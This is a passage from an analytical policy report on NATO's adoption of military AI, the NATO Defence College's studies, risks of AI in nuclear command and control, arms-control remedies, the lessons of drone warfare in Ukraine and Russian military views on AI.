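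Much of the strategy matches the advice in Lanata's foreword. Allies want to adopt AI faster, develop specific uses for it, train skilled people, build a secure data infrastructure and work with companies and universities. The two differ mainly in emphasis, as Lanata starts with speed and treats ethics as something NATO can work out along the way, while the strategy starts with the principles and presents them as a means to interoperability. The strategy also provides for risk assessments before NATO deploys a system and for test centres that develop good practice, and it devotes more space than Lanata does to protecting AI from sabotage and manipulation.

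In the 2024 revision of its strategy, NATO responded to the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. It said it was vital to use such technologies, where applicable, as soon as possible. The revision brought the strategy closer to Lanata's priorities. Allies now wanted a workforce ready for AI, which might involve retraining and having technical experts work more closely with military operations, and they called good data a prerequisite. They also promised to pay particular attention to suppliers from outside the traditional defence industry.

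The revision also addresses Dufour's problem more directly. One of its nine desired outcomes is growing interoperability between all AI systems in the Alliance. Another is "measurable steps" to build AI into allied forces through the NATO Defence Planning Process, in which NATO and each member agree on the forces that member should provide. That process is probably NATO's best tool for helping slower allies catch up, because it can give each government a specific target.

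Neither public summary includes a budget, a deadline or an explanation of how the Council would keep control of decisions that machines speed up. Neither specifies who owns shared data, but NATO also deals with data separately, and Nguyen (2024), in *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, lists a data policy among the measures of 2021. Allies adopted a principle on accountability in 2021, but in 2024 they still counted accountability in human-machine teaming among the issues that merited attention.

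### Did the College influence the strategies?

Lanata hoped that *NATO-Mation* would inform a NATO AI strategy, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Neither public summary mentions the College. The study appeared ten months before ministers agreed the strategy, so it could have influenced the drafting, and it had well-placed readers. Lanata co-chaired NATO's innovation board and said the study would help him argue for continuing his command's work. Missiroli's division contained the unit responsible for new technologies.

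Gilli may also have known the strategy's main adviser. According to an Aspen Institute biography, a former deputy head of NATO's Innovation Unit led the writing of its 2020 policy papers on AI and autonomous technologies, and was then the lead consultant for the 2021 strategy. This appears to be Edward Hunter Christie, who contributed a chapter on AI adoption to the volume that Lucarelli and colleagues edited. Gilli wrote the report of the working group connected with that volume. The two could plausibly have exchanged ideas, but this doesn't show who influenced whom.

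The similarities in content are weak evidence because the same advice was already common. At a NATO-Industry Forum in 2019, participants urged NATO to retrain its people, guard against bias and rethink procurement, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation (2023). A NATO article from November 2020 lists specialist talent, computing infrastructure and data as the main inputs to AI. NATO's own policy paper, with a five-year plan for AI, came out in the summer of 2020, months before the College's study. NATO attributes the six principles to allies' own approaches and work in international forums, which fits their close match with the American list. The College's research most likely helped strengthen a consensus already forming among officials.

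### How far adoption had come by 2026

NATO's own early uses of AI were mostly for office work. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI FELIX, an assistant that reads hundreds of incoming documents a day, labels them and sends them to the right staff. It cut processing time by 80 percent, and the command expected it to serve more than 20,000 users. The command rates it better than people at labelling documents, but gives no error rate.

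A second assistant, AIDA, runs on NATO's classified network and cites the documents it uses to answer questions. This is a modest example of Lanata's informed trust, since an officer can open the document and check the answer. The benefit depends on officers checking, and they are less likely to do so if the answers are usually right.

A system called Political-Military Assisted Decision Making is closer to the decisions that worried Hill. NATO Allied Command Transformation was developing it to work continuously, comparing new information with a structured model of NATO's strategic priorities and looking for small signs of danger. If it works, the Council will get earlier warnings and have more time to reach consensus. But frequent false alarms would take up ambassadors' time or lead them to ignore the warnings.

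NATO has also created the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, a forum for allies. NATO says the board's tasks include turning the principles into something users can apply. The NATO Innovation Fund's *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy 2026* (2026) includes the principles in an appendix.

Work with national forces has also begun. Kugajevsky, who works for the Innovation Fund, describes an exercise in Lithuania in which a NATO task force tested uncrewed systems from three of the fund's companies, so that the companies could quickly use soldiers' feedback. In The Strategist's *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight*, Criscuolo reports that NATO has approved a rapid action plan for early adoption. Criscuolo also recommends machine-readable standards, which companies could test repeatedly in the field.

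NATO can install an AI assistant in its own headquarters, but national governments decide what their forces buy. Lucarelli and colleagues raise two possible solutions. NATO could supply cloud computing to its members as a common service, much as it already provides ground surveillance, or members could keep their own AI systems and connect them, as they do with air and missile defences. Governments would probably accept connecting national systems more easily, but a commander could still receive two conflicting reports and would need an agreed way to judge the models behind them.

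## Do AI and autonomous weapons weaken deterrence?

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail or bring unacceptable losses. AI could weaken deterrence by making those losses look small. It could also mislead a government into believing that it is about to be attacked and must strike first. Misleading information is probably the more serious danger, and Gilli's 2019 brief mostly overlooks it.

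### Gilli's argument about escalation

Pessimists fear that algorithms will turn diplomatic crises into wars because machines lack political understanding and experience. Gilli takes the worry seriously but finds the long history of automated functions in weapons reassuring. Torpedoes in the late nineteenth century kept their depth and corrected their course automatically. Naval guns in the early twentieth century used mechanical fire control to hit distant targets, and aircraft later carried computers because pilots could not do all the calculations themselves.

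Gilli mainly argues that runaway escalation would require countries to have autonomous systems that have been proven in battle and can defeat most counter-measures, along with all the necessary complements. He thinks this is extremely hard to achieve, and that without it AI "can deliver very little in battle".

The historical examples are less reassuring than they seem, because a torpedo's depth control only carried out a decision an officer had already made. It did not judge whether the ship ahead was hostile, which is the kind of judgement that can start a war.

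Gilli's preconditions describe what AI needs to win battles, but an AI failure could start a war. A drone that mistakes a patrol boat for an attacker is more dangerous if nobody has tested it in combat. Competent armed forces may hold such systems back in peacetime, as Gilli expects, but a government that is losing a war may use them anyway.

He also leaves out software that doesn't fire weapons. Suppose a program combines satellite images, radio traffic and troop movements, and estimates a 90 percent chance of an attack within 12 hours. A commander who believes it may decide to strike first. If the estimate was wrong, it would have started a war even though a person made the decision and no autonomous weapon took part. Something similar nearly happened in September 1983, long before modern AI, when the Soviet early-warning system reported American missile launches that had not taken place.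 The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm.

China, Russia and the United States are now installing AI decision-support systems in both their conventional and nuclear command systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*. The two overlap, which makes mistakes more dangerous. If a satellite serves both, for example, an attack meant only to hinder conventional forces could look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

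### AI in nuclear command and control

*Controlling the danger* (Greene, 2024), written for the College, addresses this problem in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and carry decisions and orders about nuclear weapons. Greene is a research assistant at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington. The paper begins with past uses of AI in NC3 and then turns to risks and solutions, according to CNAS (2024).

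According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), automation and AI have been integral to nuclear operations for decades. The most extreme case is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a system for retaliating even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* treats it as a rare exception, since national leaders are very unlikely to let a computer decide whether to launch. Perimeter could strengthen deterrence, because an attacker could not escape retaliation by killing the leadership. But a false alarm can do more damage when such a system does more without people.

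Greene groups the risks that researchers discuss into technical failure, faulty teamwork between people and machines, and threats to strategic stability. Other work shows how each could arise.

- **Technical failure:** An enemy may manipulate the data that a system receives, and developers have found it very hard to make AI resist this. There is also no real data on fighting a nuclear war from which a system could learn, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out.
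- **Human-machine teaming:** Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warns of "false confidence" in the information that reaches leaders. Shanahan's article, the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, argues that international agreement on human control has drawn attention away from this problem.
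- **Strategic instability:** AI may get better at finding and tracking another country's missiles and submarines. That country may then doubt that enough of them would survive to retaliate, so it has a reason to build more weapons or to strike first in a crisis, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*.

Human control over launches does little to reduce strategic instability, because a country fears for its missiles when its rival can detect them. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) therefore assesses AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) separately from AI's effects on the nuclear balance and from non-nuclear weapons that use AI.

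### Declarations, reports and treaties

Greene's possible remedies are international political declarations, reporting at the United Nations, and a treaty with a limited purpose on AI-enabled nuclear weapons.

States have made the most progress through declarations. France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a paper on responsible practices for nuclear-armed states in 2022, and the United States issued a wider declaration on military AI in 2023. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) lists both but finds no governance framework devoted solely to AI and nuclear weapons.

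On 16 November 2024, nine days after the College published Greene's paper, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) reports that they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This put the first remedy into practice between the two countries whose AI rivalry matters most. But the promise was easy to make, and it did not address the quality of the information on which a leader would base that decision.

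Donald Trump and Xi went further in one respect in November 2026. After their meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control", since an officer who approves a list of targets in seconds is still involved. Bessent referred to decisions that "SI" makes, meaning superintelligence (The News International, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*), so it is unclear whether the agreement covers the ordinary software that armed forces use today.

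The reports of this agreement are based on what Bessent said. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Neither country can check whether the other is following it or the Lima statement.

Reporting to the United Nations would require more of governments, because they would have to describe their practices. The UN already collects voluntary reports on arms transfers, and a seller's report can sometimes be compared with a buyer's, but no second country can confirm a report about the software in a national warning system. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* therefore calls for independent audits as well as regular reports. Nuclear-armed states would probably resist audits, since the auditors would learn how their command systems work. Even an unaudited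 report would have some value, because officials would have to examine their own practices to write it.

A treaty is the least promising option. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, thinks verification would be daunting even with intrusive inspections. Inspectors can count missiles, but a country could change its software an hour after they leave. Political conditions have also become less favourable since Greene wrote. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

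Lin suggests that countries limit themselves. The United States has begun to do so in Section 1638 of its defence authorisation act for 2025, which calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* recommends updating existing tools rather than waiting for a treaty. It proposes regular tests of crisis hotlines, new hotlines where none exist, and advance notice of exercises with autonomous systems. These measures would help most in a false alarm, when a leader needs to ask the other side what is happening, and they do not require software inspections.

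### The College's case against a drone revolution

The College's drone papers deal with conventional war and whether cheap weapons make attacks more tempting. In *Drone warfare* (October 2022), Gilli argued that drones had not revolutionised war. He described air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding, in which both aircraft and air defences must search for targets without giving themselves away. Modern weapons are so accurate that small mistakes can be fatal.

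As Gilli defines it, a revolution would end that contest. Drones would easily get through air defences, succeed with little support from other forces, and make close combat increasingly obsolete. He tests this against the three wars with the heaviest drone use up to then.

| War | Drones against air defences | Who benefited | Fighting on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Libya, 2019–2020 | The Tripoli government lost 22 of its 24 drones, and its opponent a third to a half | The side with more outside support at the time | Infantry helped to turn the war in the government's favour |
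| Syria, 2011–2021 | Air defences systematically shot drones down | Mainly the United States and Turkey | Sieges, infantry advances and artillery dominated |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Armenia's defences had gaps and poorly trained crews | Azerbaijan, already the stronger side | Armenia surrendered after losing Shusha in a land battle |

The comparison between Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh is the best part of the brief. Azerbaijan used the same types of drone that had done badly in Libya, so it must have succeeded largely because Armenia's defences were weak and Azerbaijan's forces were better. Gilli concludes that NATO should invest in air defence and electronic warfare, which includes jamming an enemy's radio signals. He advises against a radical shift towards small, cheap robots, though he expects small drones to make battlefields deadlier.

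But his standard for a revolution is very high. Tanks and machine guns would fail it too, since both needed support from other forces and neither ended close combat. *The drone revolution?*, a later scholarly article, instead examines whether drones can ever be the main cause of victory. A weapon could pass that test in some wars but not in others.

Miletich (2024), in *Float like a butterfly, sting like a bee*, reaches the same conclusion as Gilli after taking the war in Ukraine into account. Miletich, a US Army lieutenant colonel, argues that drones do not have decisive effects, that basic adaptations can counter them, and that they have not profoundly changed military doctrine. Miletich still wants allies to modernise their air defences against drones and use drones to extend their own networks. Both Gilli and Miletich therefore think NATO has to adapt, and they disagree with the enthusiasts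 mainly about how much of its existing forces it should replace.

### What Ukraine changes

Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, thinks a drone revolution has happened. He says drones cause two-thirds of enemy losses at the front and have replaced artillery as the main striking force, according to Odessa Journal's *NATO has missed the drone revolution*. An official at Ukraine's defence ministry told Euronews (2024) that drones constantly watched an area about 20 kilometres deep along the front. Soldiers who gather there for an attack can expect the enemy to see them.

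Gilli's claim that drones favour the stronger side has held up least well. Ukraine has a smaller population and economy than Russia, but its drones contributed significantly to halting the invasion, according to Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) of the London School of Economics. This helps deterrence, because potential attackers have more reason not to invade if a smaller country can make an invasion this difficult. NATO's eastern members could learn from Ukraine's example.

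Gilli is still right about close combat, because Russian and Ukrainian soldiers continue to fight over trenches and towns. Drones have not brought either side victory. He is also right that drones need support, since both sides depend on factories, trained pilots and radio links that the enemy tries to jam.

Gilli's view of air defence needs the most revision. An attacker does not need most of its drones to get through if it can afford to lose them. According to the Washington think tank FDD (2025), Russia often sent about 100 Shahed-type drones a night in 2025, and reportedly 355 on the night of 25–26 May. A defender that fires expensive missiles at them can run short of missiles even while hitting most of its targets. Baker (2026) reports that Sir John Stringer, NATO's Deputy Supreme Allied Commander Europe, said the days of engaging every threat with fast jets and surface-to-air missiles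 are over. Gilli's advice to buy more air defence still holds, but much of that defence has to be cheap.

Simple drones such as the Iranian-designed Shahed appear to spread through copying, whereas the Gillis argued that complex weapons such as stealth fighters are hard to copy. In *Two to tango*, Fricke, Hankins and Jones (2025) find that Iran acquired Western technology partly by reverse engineering, and that Russia's use of Iranian drones has exposed weaknesses in air defences that NATO countries supplied to Ukraine. They worry that other states and armed groups will obtain the technology.

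Russia no longer depends on Iran as it once did. Iran was still helping Russia make drones in early 2025, but by then most military assistance was flowing from Russia to Iran, according to *The Pendulum Swings Back* (Lamson and Notte, 2025). In March 2026, Western intelligence reports suggested that Russia was preparing to send drones to Iran. NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte would not confirm this, according to Reader Supported News' *European Allies Worry Russia Is Preparing to Deliver Drones to Iran*.

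None of this settles much about autonomous weapons, because Gilli's brief concerns remotely piloted aircraft, whose targets are chosen by a person. Jamming may shift that choice to the drone, because a drone that can find its own target does not need a radio link in the last seconds of flight.

### Russian thinking about AI

Whether AI weakens deterrence also depends on how Russia plans to use it. *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink, 2021) reviews an article by Major General V.M. Burenok in *Military Thought*, the main journal of Russia's General Staff. Burenok heads Russia's academy of rocket and artillery sciences and earlier led research on using precision strikes to manage escalation.

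Burenok complains that Russian writers call almost any programmed device AI. He reserves the term for systems that can make decisions under serious uncertainty and with incomplete information, and that can learn and adapt by themselves. By this definition, Gilli's torpedoes and fire-control machines were automated devices rather than AI, so their safe history is weak evidence about AI.

Burenok expects AI weapons to be easier to build than AI that commands forces. A weapon has a narrow task, whereas a commander faces situations that never repeat exactly, so nobody can write rules for all of them. Automation in command therefore only prepares information for a commander. Even in this limited role, software can mislead the commander.

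He foresees drone swarms, faster target selection, cyberattacks and propaganda. The obstacles he lists are daunting, and include modelling human reasoning and communicating with soldiers in ordinary language under fire. He warns that letting a system plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms is "a very risky path". Fink notes that Russia's civilian AI sector lags behind those of the United States and China.

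Later studies describe similar caution. Bendett (2023), in *Russian military debates AI development and use*, finds that the defence ministry treats AI as a decision-making tool and that its guiding approach is to keep a human in the loop. According to CNAS (2024), Russian military writers expect machines to replace people in operations eventually, but want people to remain involved in the near term. These are stated intentions, which Russia may drop if autonomy offers an advantage in Ukraine.

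### More room for error

In a 2026 report for the Atlantic Council, Kunertova agrees with Gilli that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability. Enemies have long stolen data, deceived sensors and damaged equipment. But Kunertova thinks the consequences grow once commanders depend on AI, because its speed and opacity leave more room for human error and miscalculation. Bad data can confuse officers who are already short of time. If a complex system fails, they may be unable to tell whether the cause was an accident or an attack.

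Kunertova considers people the most vulnerable part of the system, ahead of its data, algorithms and computers. Greene has a similar concern about human-machine teaming. This vulnerability also explains why Gilli's preconditions offer so little protection, since people can misread even a system that has been proven in battle.

The report is more reassuring about nuclear weapons. At a workshop in Washington, experts considered an imaginary attack on the Baltic region by masses of AI-enabled drones. Their preferred responses were diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They considered it unacceptable for NATO to use a nuclear explosion to disable the drones' electronics. Kunertova concludes that the target, the damage and the number of deaths drive escalation, whether or not a weapon uses AI. But experts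 in a calm discussion may be more restrained than leaders under attack, and the exercise does not show how Russia would respond.

Two of Kunertova's recommendations would be hard to combine with other safeguards. The first is that NATO hide its sensitive AI systems from adversaries, which would limit what allies could report at the United Nations under Greene's proposal. The second is that NATO agree on escalation thresholds and give commanders authority in advance for cases where time is short. That could prevent paralysis in a real attack, but in a false alarm it would leave less time for someone to notice the mistake.
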